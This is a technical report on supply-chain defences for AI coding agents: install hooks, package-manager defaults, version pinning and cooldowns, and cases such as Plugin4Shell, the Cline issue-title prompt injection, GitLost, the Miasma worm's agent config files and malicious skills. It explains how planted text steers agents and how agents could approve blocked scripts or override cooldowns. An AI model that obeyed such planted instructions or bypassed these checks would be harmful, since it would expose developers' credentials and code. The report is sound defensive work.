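The easiest defence is to add a security instruction to the agent's prompt. Bagmar and Saraf tried three increasingly specific ones on the three Codex models. The models detected the hidden registry in 0% of runs with no instruction, and in 33%, 87% and 93% as the instructions became more specific, with 15 runs at each level. They never detected a vulnerable version, because the two more specific prompts mentioned names and sources but not versions. When a different prompt told Sonnet to check versions for known flaws, it refused one vulnerable package in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10.

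A developer who relies on prompts therefore has to think of every kind of problem in advance. A review after the installation doesn't require this, but it comes too late to prevent harm. Sonnet installed the package from the local registry in all ten runs, and each time it identified the problem when the user casually asked for a security review afterward.

The researchers also wrote a hook for Claude Code, in about 400 lines of Python, that inspects pip install commands before they run. It checks whether each package has a name resembling a popular one, exists on PyPI and is at least 30 days old. It also looks for unfamiliar registries, including any hidden in manifests, and for the variable that redirects pip's configuration, and it checks pinned versions against the OSV vulnerability database. If any check finds a problem, the hook blocks the command.

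The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios tested. It missed the package named in the error message, which exists on PyPI and looks ordinary. Every agent had refused that package without help. In a test for false alarms, the name and source checks flagged 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most downloaded packages. Each has a name that differs by one letter from another popular package's name, as tomli does from toml.

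Both results probably make the hook look better than it is. The researchers built it for these scenarios, and the false-alarm test used popular packages, which are the least likely to look suspicious. That test also left out the vulnerability check, which would probably stop many ordinary installations. A rough GitHub search found about 155,000 repositories that pin a vulnerable version of one of 20 popular Python packages.

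The published outline of the hook also has two weaknesses that anyone copying it should fix. It checks only pip install commands, so an agent that follows the README and runs `make setup` would bypass the check. The paper still counts the Makefile attack as caught, presumably because the test command set the configuration variable openly. Zhu and colleagues report a similar problem with restrictions in existing harnesses, where an agent could sometimes reach a blocked operation through another permitted command. The second weakness is that the outline accepts any registry address that contains a trusted name. Comparing the complete host name would be safer.

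Sharma and colleagues built a hook that also inspects manifests before the agent's edit is saved. It blocks packages that do not exist and version constraints that exclude the latest release, and gives the agent a replacement. This covers files that involve no install command, such as build workflows. But the hook allows install commands that specify no version, and it cannot fully read manifests written as programs, such as Python's setup.py. Requiring the latest release also conflicts with a cooldown, which delays the use of new releases.

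A hook's message has to reach the model in a form the model will accept as legitimate. In the harness OpenCode, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treated the message as possible prompt injection in 9 of 30 build-workflow runs with the hook, and in two runs it kept an outdated version as a result. OpenCode had passed on the hook's text as an error from the file-writing tool, without identifying its source. Claude Code labels such messages as hook feedback and instructs the model to treat them as coming from the user, and Opus followed them without objection.

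### What package managers block by default

npm 12 blocks more than install scripts. It also refuses packages that come directly from a Git repository or a web address unless the user allows them, according to GitHub. Blocking scripts alone had left a gap, because a Git dependency could replace the program that npm uses to fetch Git repositories, and so run an attacker's code even with scripts switched off. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) describes the problem. npm 12 also blocks the automatic compilation of native code, which used to run even for packages without an install script (GitHub).

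When npm skips a script, the installation continues, and npm lists the affected packages at the end. According to npm's documentation, the project's list of approved scripts does not cover global installations or npx, because neither has a project manifest. Blocking install scripts gives little protection with npx, since npx runs the package itself.

pnpm, an alternative package manager for the npm registry, turned scripts off in January 2025, according to dates that the blogger Robert took from the registry. An unapproved script now makes the whole installation fail, and pnpm refuses indirect dependencies from Git repositories and web addresses (pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*). It also waits until a new release is a day old. These defaults date from version 11, described by Kochan, in *pnpm 11.0*, and version 12 keeps its settings (Kochan, in *pnpm 12.0*).

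OpenSourceMalware's *npm v12* welcomes npm's decision to block scripts by default but warns that this helps only if the block stays in place. Agents make that harder because npm and pnpm both have commands for approving scripts, and an agent that can edit the manifest can add an approval itself. If a blocked script makes an installation fail, approving the script is the obvious next step for an agent trying to finish its task. A hook should therefore require a person's consent for new approvals.

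Python's tools are more permissive. pip builds packages from source when no suitable wheel exists, unless the user restricts it to wheels. pip's *Announcement* of version 26.2 mentions settings that restrict installations to wheels or to releases uploaded before a given date, but both remain optional. uv, an alternative to pip, also built packages from source by default in its 2025 releases. Those releases searched any extra registries before PyPI and stopped at the first one with a matching name. This prevents a high version number on PyPI from displacing a private package, but it also lets an untrusted extra registry replace any public package by offering one with the same name.

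### A safer way to install

A good procedure separates resolution from installation, so that a check can inspect the complete list of packages before their code runs.

1. Set the permitted registries outside the project, in configuration that the agent cannot edit, and block all other addresses at the network level. The block works regardless of whether the wrong address came from a README, a manifest or a Makefile. If a project needs another registry, a person adds it.

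2. Start a disposable container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project and no credentials. It should contain no publishing tokens, cloud keys or access to the developer's home folder. If private packages require a login, use a token that can only read them.

3. Turn install scripts off and resolve the dependencies without installing them. `npm install --package-lock-only` and `pnpm install --lockfile-only` do this for JavaScript, and `uv lock` and the experimental `pip lock` do it for Python. The Python tools may need to run a package's build code merely to find out its dependencies, so restrict them to wheels or keep this step inside the container too.

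4. Check every entry in the resulting lockfile, including the indirect dependencies. The name has to pass the checks for invented and misspelled packages, the source has to be a permitted registry, and the entry should have a hash. Look up each version in a vulnerability database, and ask a person about known flaws instead of blocking them all.

5. Install exactly what the lockfile lists, with `npm ci`, `pnpm install --frozen-lockfile` or `uv sync --locked`. pip gained experimental support for installing from a lockfile in version 26.1, according to PyPA's *Announcement*. Import the project and run its tests inside the container, because a malicious package may wait until then.

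Bagmar and Saraf also recommend checking the resolved packages, because commands such as `uv sync` install packages without naming any of them.

The container is necessary because a package can pass every check and still be malicious. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library for working with language models, under its real name. People downloaded them more than 119,000 times in under three hours. The name and the source were correct, and a vulnerability database cannot list an attack before it is discovered. If the container holds no credentials, such a package has much less to steal.

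Zhu and colleagues measured the added effect of network restrictions in two tasks. In one, the agent had to repair a lockfile while a package's install script tried to send data to an outside server. Blocking the network reduced the share of attack goals achieved across both tasks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of legitimate requirements met by 24.5 percentage points. Almost all of that loss came from steps that needed the network, and local work was unaffected. Allowing access only to approved registries should recover part of the loss, though the study did not test this.

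The procedure takes work to set up and maintain because somebody has to review each exception, such as a package that needs an install script to compile a component or a Python package that has no wheel. Teams also can't assume that their harness already provides the protection. Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 security features across 40 harnesses, and 109 of them were off by default.

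## Choosing, pinning and updating dependency versions

An agent can choose the right package from the right registry and still install the wrong version. An old release may have a flaw that attackers know how to exploit, and a release published today may contain malware that nobody has noticed yet. When an agent adds a dependency, it decides which version to install now and how freely that version may change later. How freely it may change depends on how the project refers to the package.

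### Four ways to refer to a version

Most packages number their releases in three parts, as in 1.2.0. By convention, the first number goes up when an update may break existing code, the second when it adds features and the third when it only fixes bugs. A version range accepts every release between two limits. In npm's notation, `^1.2.0` means anything from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and `npm install` writes this kind of range by default. Ranges deliver bug fixes quickly, but *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that they deliver malicious releases just as quickly. For that reason, attackers often number their malware as a bug-fix release.

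Writing `1.2.0` alone pins the package to an exact version. This keeps out a malicious 1.2.1, but the package's own dependencies still follow the ranges its authors chose. A version number also doesn't identify a file's contents, so a different registry could supply another file under the same number.

A lockfile with hashes closes both gaps, since it also covers indirect dependencies and the package manager rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. It doesn't help if the locked version was already malicious, and it preserves old flaws until somebody updates it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which many Python developers use as a lockfile, isn't one, because it records only names and versions, not hashes.

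Some dependencies come directly from a Git repository, including agent plugins and actions, which are reusable steps from other projects that run in GitHub's build workflows. If a workflow refers to an action by branch, each run executes whatever is on that branch at the time, often with a token that can write to the repository. Red Hat (2026) lists this among the risks of sharing plugins. The action's owner can also move a tag, such as v4, to different code. A commit hash identifies the same snapshot even if a branch or tag moves, but it does not cover anything the code downloads when it runs.

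### Plugin4Shell

A commit hash helps only if the tool confirms that it received that commit. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, describes a flaw in how the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins.

According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the agents requested the pinned hash from Git but never checked which commit Git delivered. Git looks up branch names as well as hashes, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could choose a branch name that made Git deliver other code, while the agent still treated the pin as honoured. This could happen even if the catalogue that listed the plugin was trustworthy and its pin was correct. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, as Trent notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026), so an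 installed plugin could change without any action by the user.

Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 in June, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google, which is retiring Gemini CLI, told AIR it would not patch the tool. As of 27 September, Digital Matters had found no sign of a fix for Copilot. Teams that write their own installation tools can avoid the same mistake by comparing the full hash of the commit Git checked out with the pin, and stopping if they differ.

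### Why pinning the manifest is not enough

He et al. tested the common advice to pin every dependency in the manifest. For 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, they made a copy of the manifest with every direct dependency pinned. They then had npm work out the full set of packages for the original and pinned manifests as of five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. In each set, they counted the floating dependencies, where npm would automatically install a malicious update.

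Pinning hardly changed the average, which fell from 432 floating dependencies to 428. A typical repository had 11 direct dependencies in its production code and 150 indirect ones, and the developer controls only the 11. In large projects, pinning made matters worse. The researchers' statistical model gives its effect as

change in ln(floating dependencies + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(number of packages).

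This works out to about 17% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 50 packages and about 13% more for one with 2,000. The effect changes sign at 498 packages (slightly lower if calculated from these rounded coefficients), and 26% of the GitHub repositories were at least that large.

The increase comes from how npm handles conflicts. If two parts of a project need the same package, npm tries to find one version that suits both. A pin makes that harder, so npm more often installs two versions side by side, and the extra one may bring in dependencies with their own version ranges. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package. With those, pinning in the manifest would do little good but wouldn't cause this increase, although conflicts would take more work to resolve.

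Pinning also left projects with older code. The average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities rose from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. These figures are based on the assumption that nobody updates anything by hand for a year, so they show what happens when a project pins its dependencies and then neglects them.

The paper's title is broader than its result. For applications, He and colleagues recommend committing a lockfile, which also pins indirect dependencies, and 44% of the repositories in their sample had done so. Libraries can't protect their users this way, because npm ignores a library's lockfile when others install it. The researchers estimate that if the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and vetted every update, an attack on a popular package would reach 30% fewer downloads on average.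 If npm allowed packages to pass on their lockfiles, the reduction would be 76%. Both estimates assume that those maintainers recognise every malicious update immediately.

Whoever pins a version takes on the job of updating it. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (Vikram, Agarwal and Padhye, 2025) uses the term "stale pin" when a Java library is released with an old version of a dependency although a newer one was already available. *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies: Pinning or Floating?* (Rahman, Marley and colleagues, 2025) compares pinning with floating in npm, PyPI and Cargo. Sharma and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that pinned dependencies become outdated.

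### Which versions agents choose

That drift takes time, but an agent can also choose a version that is already old. Singla and colleagues checked 117,062 dependency changes in seven package ecosystems against the vulnerabilities known when each pull request was submitted. When agents added or updated a dependency, they picked a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases (924 of 37,574), compared with 1.64% for humans (659 of 40,110). A patched version already existed for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Upgrading to the patched version required a new major version in 37% of the agents' cases, compared with 13% of the humans', which suggests that agents were choosing much older releases.

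The researchers also subtracted the number of changes that introduced vulnerabilities from the number that fixed them. The result was −98 for agents (826 fixes and 924 introductions) and +1,316 for humans (1,975 fixes and 659 introductions).

The net figures are a poor measure of skill, because the two groups were probably doing different work. The researchers did not match the tasks, and they describe the human data only as a contextual baseline. Human pull requests averaged about 9.6 dependency changes, compared with about 1.6 for agents. Someone who changes ten dependencies at once may well be doing a clean-up, which routinely removes old flaws. Removing a vulnerable package counts as a fix, and the published shares imply that 37% of the human changes were removals, compared with 29.5% of the agents'. A handful of pull requests that deleted old parts of a project could explain much of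 the +1,316, but the paper doesn't show how the fixes are distributed across pull requests.

Counting by pull request reverses the ranking, with humans introducing about ten vulnerable versions per 100 pull requests and agents fewer than three. That comparison isn't fair either, because people change more dependencies in each pull request. The error rates per version chosen, 2.46% for agents and 1.64% for humans, are more informative. They are good evidence that agents pick vulnerable versions when better ones exist, but weak evidence that agents are 50% more likely than people to do so.

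Sharma and colleagues tested how often newer models, acting as agents, choose a version that excludes the latest release. They wrote 60 short tasks, ten for each of six ecosystems. Each task asked for a feature without mentioning a dependency, and each agent attempted it three times. In the runs where the agent declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose a stale version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

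GitHub Actions accounted for more than half of these. In all 30 runs of each model, the agents chose stale versions because they wrote version tags from memory. They typically asked for v4 of the action that downloads a repository's code, when the current release was v7.0.1. v4 is also a movable tag, so it did not pin the version. Leaving out GitHub Actions lowers the stale rates to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

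The agents did best where a command looks up the version for them. Neither model produced a stale version with npm or PyPI, where they mostly used such commands. With Maven, a package system for Java, the agents used no such command. Opus consulted the Maven registry in 24 of 30 runs and chose a stale version in 6, while DeepSeek consulted it in only 14 and chose a stale version in 19. Looking up the version didn't always lead to the latest release. DeepSeek twice used a search index that was out of date, and once it found the latest release of a database connector but chose an older one "for predictability."

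With the researchers' manifest-checking hook, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs (93%) and DeepSeek in 52 of 54 (96%). For GitHub Actions, the hook also replaced the movable tag with a pinned commit hash. Two of the three Opus failures involved a part of the manifest that the hook could not read. In the third, the agent kept an older version for compatibility.

A stale version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and it may be the right choice. One task called for a program that runs on Java 7, which requires an old release of the Kotlin language. The measure also counts a dependency as fresh if its requirement permits the latest release, so an agent could get a perfect score without pinning anything. For example, the Python requirement `requests>=2.31.0` counts as fresh, but it would also allow a malicious release published tomorrow.

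### Taking the latest release or waiting

A hook that insists on the latest release would have been dangerous on 24 March 2026. Attackers had obtained the publishing token for the Python library LiteLLM through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process used. They used the token to publish two versions that stole credentials. Willison (2026) noted that day that installing the second version was enough to trigger the malware, even if no program imported it.

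PyPI's staff received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the releases at 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installations were fetching the newest version without a pin, based on the 119,000 downloads in that time and LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute. Either a lockfile from the day before or a rule to wait one day before installing new releases would have kept the malware out. The same campaign hit another package, telnyx, whose malicious release was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

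Waiting can be just as dangerous when a new release fixes a flaw that attackers can already use. On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, nicknamed PHP2Shell. By 26 October, attackers had used them to break into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, SC Media UK reported that month. Many projects get PHP from a container image, which an update tool can delay like any other dependency, and a seven-day delay would have held back the fix until after those break-ins. Such flaws are not rare. The tongue-in-cheek timeline *2 Shell 2 Furious* lists eight between July and October 2026, and it covers only flaws with names in this style.

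### What a cooldown costs

A cooldown protects against malicious releases but delays security fixes, so its length is a trade-off. Suppose a project waits d days before it installs any new release. The number of times a year it can expect attackers to get in is roughly

C(d) = m × S(d) + e × f × h × d.

Here m is the number of malicious releases a year that the project would install if it never waited, and S(d) is the share of those releases still undetected after d days. The number of security fixes the project needs each year is f, and h is the daily chance that somebody exploits a given flaw before the project installs its fix. The share of fixes that have to wait is e, which equals 1 if the cooldown has no exceptions.

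The first term drops quickly at first, while the second grows by the same amount every day. Waiting another day is worthwhile as long as m × [S(d) − S(d + 1)] is greater than e × f × h.

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the formula. In this example, one project in 50 would install a malicious release each year, and 20% of such releases are still undetected after one day, 10% after three, 5% after seven and 4% after fourteen. Each project needs five important fixes a year, and each day that a fix is delayed carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack through the flaw it repairs. For the last column, an exception lets nine out of ten security fixes through immediately.

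| Cooldown | Compromises a year per 10,000 projects, no exception | With an exception for security fixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 1 day | 45 | 40.5 |
| 3 days | 35 | 21.5 |
| 7 days | 45 | 13.5 |
| 14 days | 78 | 15 |

With these numbers, the best of the listed periods is three days if there is no exception and seven days if there is one. The first day brings most of the benefit in both columns. At seven days, the exception cuts the total by more than two thirds, so having it matters more than choosing between three days and seven.

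The most uncertain input is how quickly malware is detected. The malware in LiteLLM was detected within hours, but He and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ohm and colleagues in which malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Malware in a popular package is probably found much sooner, though the backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 went unnoticed for about five weeks after its release, so no cooldown of ordinary length would have stopped it. The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of waiting for ordinary bug fixes and new features.

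### Who installs first

One objection to cooldowns is that if everybody waits, nobody will be left to discover the malware. The LiteLLM case partly supports this. According to Trend Micro, people discovered the attack because a bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, which crashed their machines. Integrity360 puts the discovery 56 minutes after the release of the second version. If every user had been waiting out a cooldown, no user's machine would have crashed. Better-written malware might have lasted longer even without cooldowns.

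But people can examine a release without using it in a real project. Security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware, and reports from a pool of trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine, which is how PyPI stopped the telnyx release. Language models have also made this easier. Willison describes how Callum McMahon, who reported the LiteLLM malware, used Claude to confirm it in a fresh copy of the package inside an isolated container. Some users will also always install a release early because they need something in it.

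The objection barely matters for a single team, because its waiting has little effect on how soon somebody finds the malware. It becomes more serious as more projects wait. Detection then depends more on scanners, and attackers have more reason to write malware that scanners miss or that stays inactive until the usual cooldown has passed.

### Cooldowns and update bots

Most projects have not yet chosen to wait before adopting new versions of their dependencies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's bot for opening pull requests that update dependencies. Dependabot gained a cooldown setting in July 2025, and by the end of April 2026 only 135 of the repositories, or 9%, had used it. Of the 92 that gave a recognisable reason, 83 mentioned security.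 In 43 cases, the change was prompted by a warning from a security linter, a program that checks configuration files for risky settings.

The most common delay was seven days, used in 157 of the 244 cases where a repository set a general delay for a package ecosystem. None of the repositories gave up the cooldown entirely, but a few exempted particular packages, such as cryptographic libraries that need patches quickly.

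The cooldown setting can also fail without anyone noticing. One repository misnamed it and had no delay, and in two others an unsupported cooldown kept Dependabot from running. GitHub has since made a three-day delay the default for routine updates, while security updates remain immediate. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their data don't show that either three or seven days is best.

Update bots are useful because people forget to update. In a 2017 study cited by Tanaka et al. and Sharma et al., projects with automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without them, although developers merged only about a third of those requests. But bots can also speed up an attack. Without a cooldown, daily updates and automatic merging can bring a malicious release into a project before anyone has read about it. Earlier research found that 56% of the Dependabot schedules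 in its sample were daily and that outside tools automatically merged 8% of the bot's pull requests.

A Dependabot cooldown doesn't restrain a coding agent, because it applies only to Dependabot's own pull requests. An agent that runs an install command gets whatever the package manager allows, so the delay has to be set there as well. npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun, uv and pip all have such a setting, and PyPI advises developers to apply it to the whole machine instead of project by project. In pip and uv, a single command-line option can override the setting, so an agent could bypass it to finish its task sooner.

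### A policy for agents

A team can hold an agent to a version policy only if a hook or a build workflow can check each rule. The following rules use a seven-day cooldown, but three days would also be defensible, particularly for a team that handles security exceptions slowly.

1. Every application commits a lockfile with hashes, and its build workflows install only from that file. The build fails if a pull request changes the manifest but leaves the lockfile out of step. Libraries keep ranges in their manifests so that their users receive fixes, and use a lockfile for their own tests.

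2. Actions and plugins are referred to by full commit hash, with the version number in a comment for human readers. The tool that fetches them compares the commit it received with the pin.

3. The agent looks up versions in the registry and never relies on memory. It takes the newest stable release that is at least seven days old and has no known vulnerability. A hook like the one Sharma and colleagues built can enforce this if it compares the agent's choice with the newest release that meets these conditions, instead of with the newest release of all.

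4. If the agent needs an older version, it gives the reason in the pull request, for instance that the program has to run on Java 7. A version with a known vulnerability needs a person's consent before installation.

5. A release less than seven days old may go in if a public vulnerability database lists the project's current version as affected and the new one as fixed. The exception covers that package alone, and any new indirect dependencies still have to meet the age limit. Release notes, README files and comments don't count as evidence, because an attacker who publishes a malicious release can describe it as an urgent fix.

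6. The cooldown settings are kept outside the project, where the agent can't edit them, and a hook blocks any command that overrides them. Only a person or the update bot can use the exception in rule 5.

7. The update bot checks for new releases every day, and a named person is responsible for its pull requests. An agent may repair code that an update breaks, but may not merge the update itself.

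The fifth rule misses fixes that vendors don't announce. Claude Code 2.1.179 fixed the Plugin4Shell vulnerability in June 2026, but the fix isn't listed in its release notes. As of 18 September, no vendor had published an advisory and the flaw had no entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to reporting cited by Digital Matters. A team that installed routine updates a week after release would have had the fix before the end of June, but one that updated only in response to advisories would have had no reason to install it.

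## Limiting what outside text and add-ons can make an agent do

A version policy covers the packages an agent installs, but the agent also acts on text that doesn't come through a package manager. In a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can write some of that text. Outsiders can also influence an agent through skills, plugins and editor extensions, which add instructions or code to its setup.

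### How outside text reaches the model

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats planted text as an instruction. It is hard to prevent because the model receives outside text, such as a bug report, in the same stream as the developer's request and the project's rules files. The harness may label each part, but the labels are also text. Training makes a model more likely to follow the labels but does not guarantee that it will.

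The risk depends on who can write a text and how much weight the model gives it. Any GitHub user can write an issue title (an issue is a bug report or request) or a comment. Changing the documentation usually takes an accepted pull request, but an agent that reviews pull requests reads the changes before anyone accepts them. Rules files and agent settings are as hard to change as documentation, but the harness presents them as the developer's own wishes, so the model is probably more likely to follow a malicious instruction there.

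### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent with several million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a build workflow that started Claude whenever somebody opened an issue, to sort the issue and reply. The workflow inserted the issue's title into the prompt and let the model run shell commands. The maintainers also turned on a setting that let any GitHub user trigger the workflow.

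Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw within days and describes it in *Clinejection*. He planted an instruction in an issue title in his own copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 followed it in every attempt, installing a package whose install script ran Khan's code before the model could inspect it. In Bagmar and Saraf's later tests, every agent ignored a package recommended in an error message. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and wording differed and Cline's workflow put the title directly into the prompt. They do suggest that resistance to one kind of planted text is weak evidence of resistance to another.

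The triage workflow could only read the code and write to issues, according to Cline's *Post-mortem*, and it held no publishing credentials. But it shared a cache (files saved so that later runs don't have to download them again) with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. An intruder in the triage workflow could tamper with the cached files, which the nightly workflow would then run with access to the publishing tokens. Those tokens could also publish production releases, because the two extension stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and on npm the nightly and production versions shared a package.

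Khan reported all this privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times without a substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day, an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had Cline credentials that still worked. Khan forwarded the message, and Cline replied that it had revoked every exposed token, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. Cline had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

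On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only thing it added was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. The security company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, based on the time given in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token, so the release was live for about eight hours. LWN (2026) cites the grith.ai blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

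The accounts differ on how harmful the release was. Cline says it delivered no malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate project, but Likhith calls the install script malicious. The blog quoted by LWN emphasizes OpenClaw's full access to the system. Nobody disputes that users got a program they hadn't agreed to, or that the same token could have been used to deliver something worse.

It is also uncertain how the attacker got the token. The grith.ai blog states as fact that it was through the injected issue title. Khan found failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February that match the traces of a public tool he wrote for tampering with caches, but he could not tell whether the intruder had come in through the triage agent. He calls the agent the most obvious path, and Cline describes no other.

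Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which reduced the exposure. That rule applies to releases made through Cline's workflow, but someone with a valid token can bypass that workflow, as the npm release showed. Cline's audit found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions.

Several ordinary controls could each have broken the chain.

| Weak point | Control |
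|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | A maintainer starts it after looking at the issue |
| The agent could run shell commands | A triage agent gets tools to read files and suggest replies, and nothing else |
| Triage and release workflows shared a cache | Release workflows use no cache |
| Nightly tokens could publish production releases | Nightly versions have their own publisher account and package name |
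| The exposed token survived the clean-up | Someone tests that the old token no longer works |
| Users installed the new release at once | Users wait a day before installing new releases |

None of these controls has to recognise a hostile issue title.

### Agents in build workflows

GitHub sells a product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, for running agents in build workflows. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed attackers would sometimes trick the agent, so they limited what a tricked agent can reach.

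The agent runs in a container that holds no secrets, and a separate program outside the container adds the language model key to each request. A firewall restricts which internet addresses the agent can contact. The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes. The system holds these proposals until the agent has finished, then checks them against fixed rules. The workflow's author decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, for instance at most three pull requests per run. The checks can also remove secrets and web addresses from the text of the proposals.

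GitHub says this separation adds one job to each workflow. Keeping the agent useful without access to secrets was harder, because coding tasks need compilers, scripts and other tools. GitHub therefore gives the agent read-only access to the host machine's files and hides sensitive locations.

Caches need the same separation. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* divides an agent's stored data by trust level, so a run triggered by a stranger can't write data that a more trusted run later uses.

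An agent with read-only repository access can still leak data. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security published in July 2026. A public issue steered an agent into leaking private data, because the agent could read the organisation's private repositories and post public comments. The leak required untrusted text, access to private data and a public outlet, so removing any of them would have prevented it. A triage agent has to read strangers' issues and usually has to answer them, so access to private data is the one to remove. The agent's token should cover only the public repository it serves.

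### Project files that run commands

Opening a project can run its code before the model has read anything. Editors, agents and package managers read settings from the project folder, and some settings contain a command for the tool to run when the folder opens or a session starts. Developers use these commands for legitimate tasks, such as checking that everyone has the right tool versions.

The Miasma worm used such settings to steal credentials in June 2026. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines a commit the worm made to the repository of a JavaScript table component. The commit looked like a routine dependency update but added six files. One was a script that steals credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub. The other five existed only to start it, through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and npm. Commits to other repositories used Composer and Bundler, package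 managers for PHP and Ruby. SafeDep counts 121 affected repositories.

Claude Code and Gemini CLI can run a command when a session starts, and VS Code can run one when a folder opens. The package managers run commands when someone installs dependencies or runs tests. Cursor's rules file contained a plain-English instruction for the agent to run the script. A scanner that checks for suspicious settings would have found no settings to parse in that file, and a dependency scan doesn't cover any of these editor and agent files.

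The attackers also reached a Microsoft repository, Azure/durabletask, through a contributor's compromised account. Forkast reports that they dated the commit to 2020 and marked it so that the automatic checks would skip it. According to Tenable, the worm also searches the home folder on infected machines for agents' settings and adds its own start-up command to them. Deleting the infected project therefore doesn't remove the malware, which starts again with the next agent session.

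Most of these tools ask once whether the user trusts a folder, but developers often agree without reading the prompt. Codex also stores a hash of each hook's definition and won't run a new or changed hook until the user approves it. That approval doesn't cover the contents of a script that the hook calls.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) shows that other settings can bypass the safeguard. A project can name a local tool server, a program that gives the agent extra functions, and Codex starts it once the user trusts the folder. Claude Code has no equivalent approval step for hooks, and a project setting could make its harness run a program from the repository in place of Git. Both programs ran before the user typed a prompt, without involving the model.

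Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. Its researchers recommend treating the trust prompt as a request to run the project's setup script. Searching the project for risky settings before trusting it is worthwhile, but an attack can still succeed if the developer misses one.

### How many skills are malicious

An agent skill combines some of the risks of a package with those of a rules file. It can contain scripts that run with the user's permissions, and it gives the model instructions to follow. Three large studies in 2026 searched public registries for malicious skills.

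| Study | Skills examined | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | about 134,000 | 131 | 0.10% |
| *MalSkills* (2026) | about 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |

Liu and colleagues scanned every skill for 14 suspicious patterns and found matches in 4,287. They ran those skills in closed containers stocked with fake credentials and watched for theft, hidden network traffic and similar behaviour. Two researchers then reviewed the remaining 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. More than half of the 157 came from a single actor who imitated well-known brands. The registries removed them all.

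These rates are lower bounds. Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each container after 60 seconds, so they could have missed attacks that start later. Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms, and they separately counted another 80 skills that contain attack tools but don't target their own user.

A rate of 0.1% to 0.3% matters because teams install many skills. If a team picked 50 at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 5% at the lowest rate in the table and 12% at the highest. Real teams don't choose at random. Popular skills may get more scrutiny, but attackers also try to make theirs popular.

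Single registries have fared much worse. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco report of more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, or roughly 20% of everything there. That implies a registry of only about 4,000 skills, so a few mass uploads could account for much of it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces most of its 703 malicious ClawHub skills to a few large campaigns. *Technical Report* (2026) lists only 76 from an older copy of ClawHub, but its researchers ran out of time to check everything their detectors had flagged. Counts also depend on how a study treats copies, and *Technical Report* counted the same skill again if it appeared under a new name or author.

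Most of the skills in *MalSkillBench* do what malicious packages have long done, such as stealing credentials. But the agent is in the middle of a task, so the skill can present the theft as a step in that task, for instance by describing access to credentials as setting up a login. One skill installed a start-up command that fetched the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

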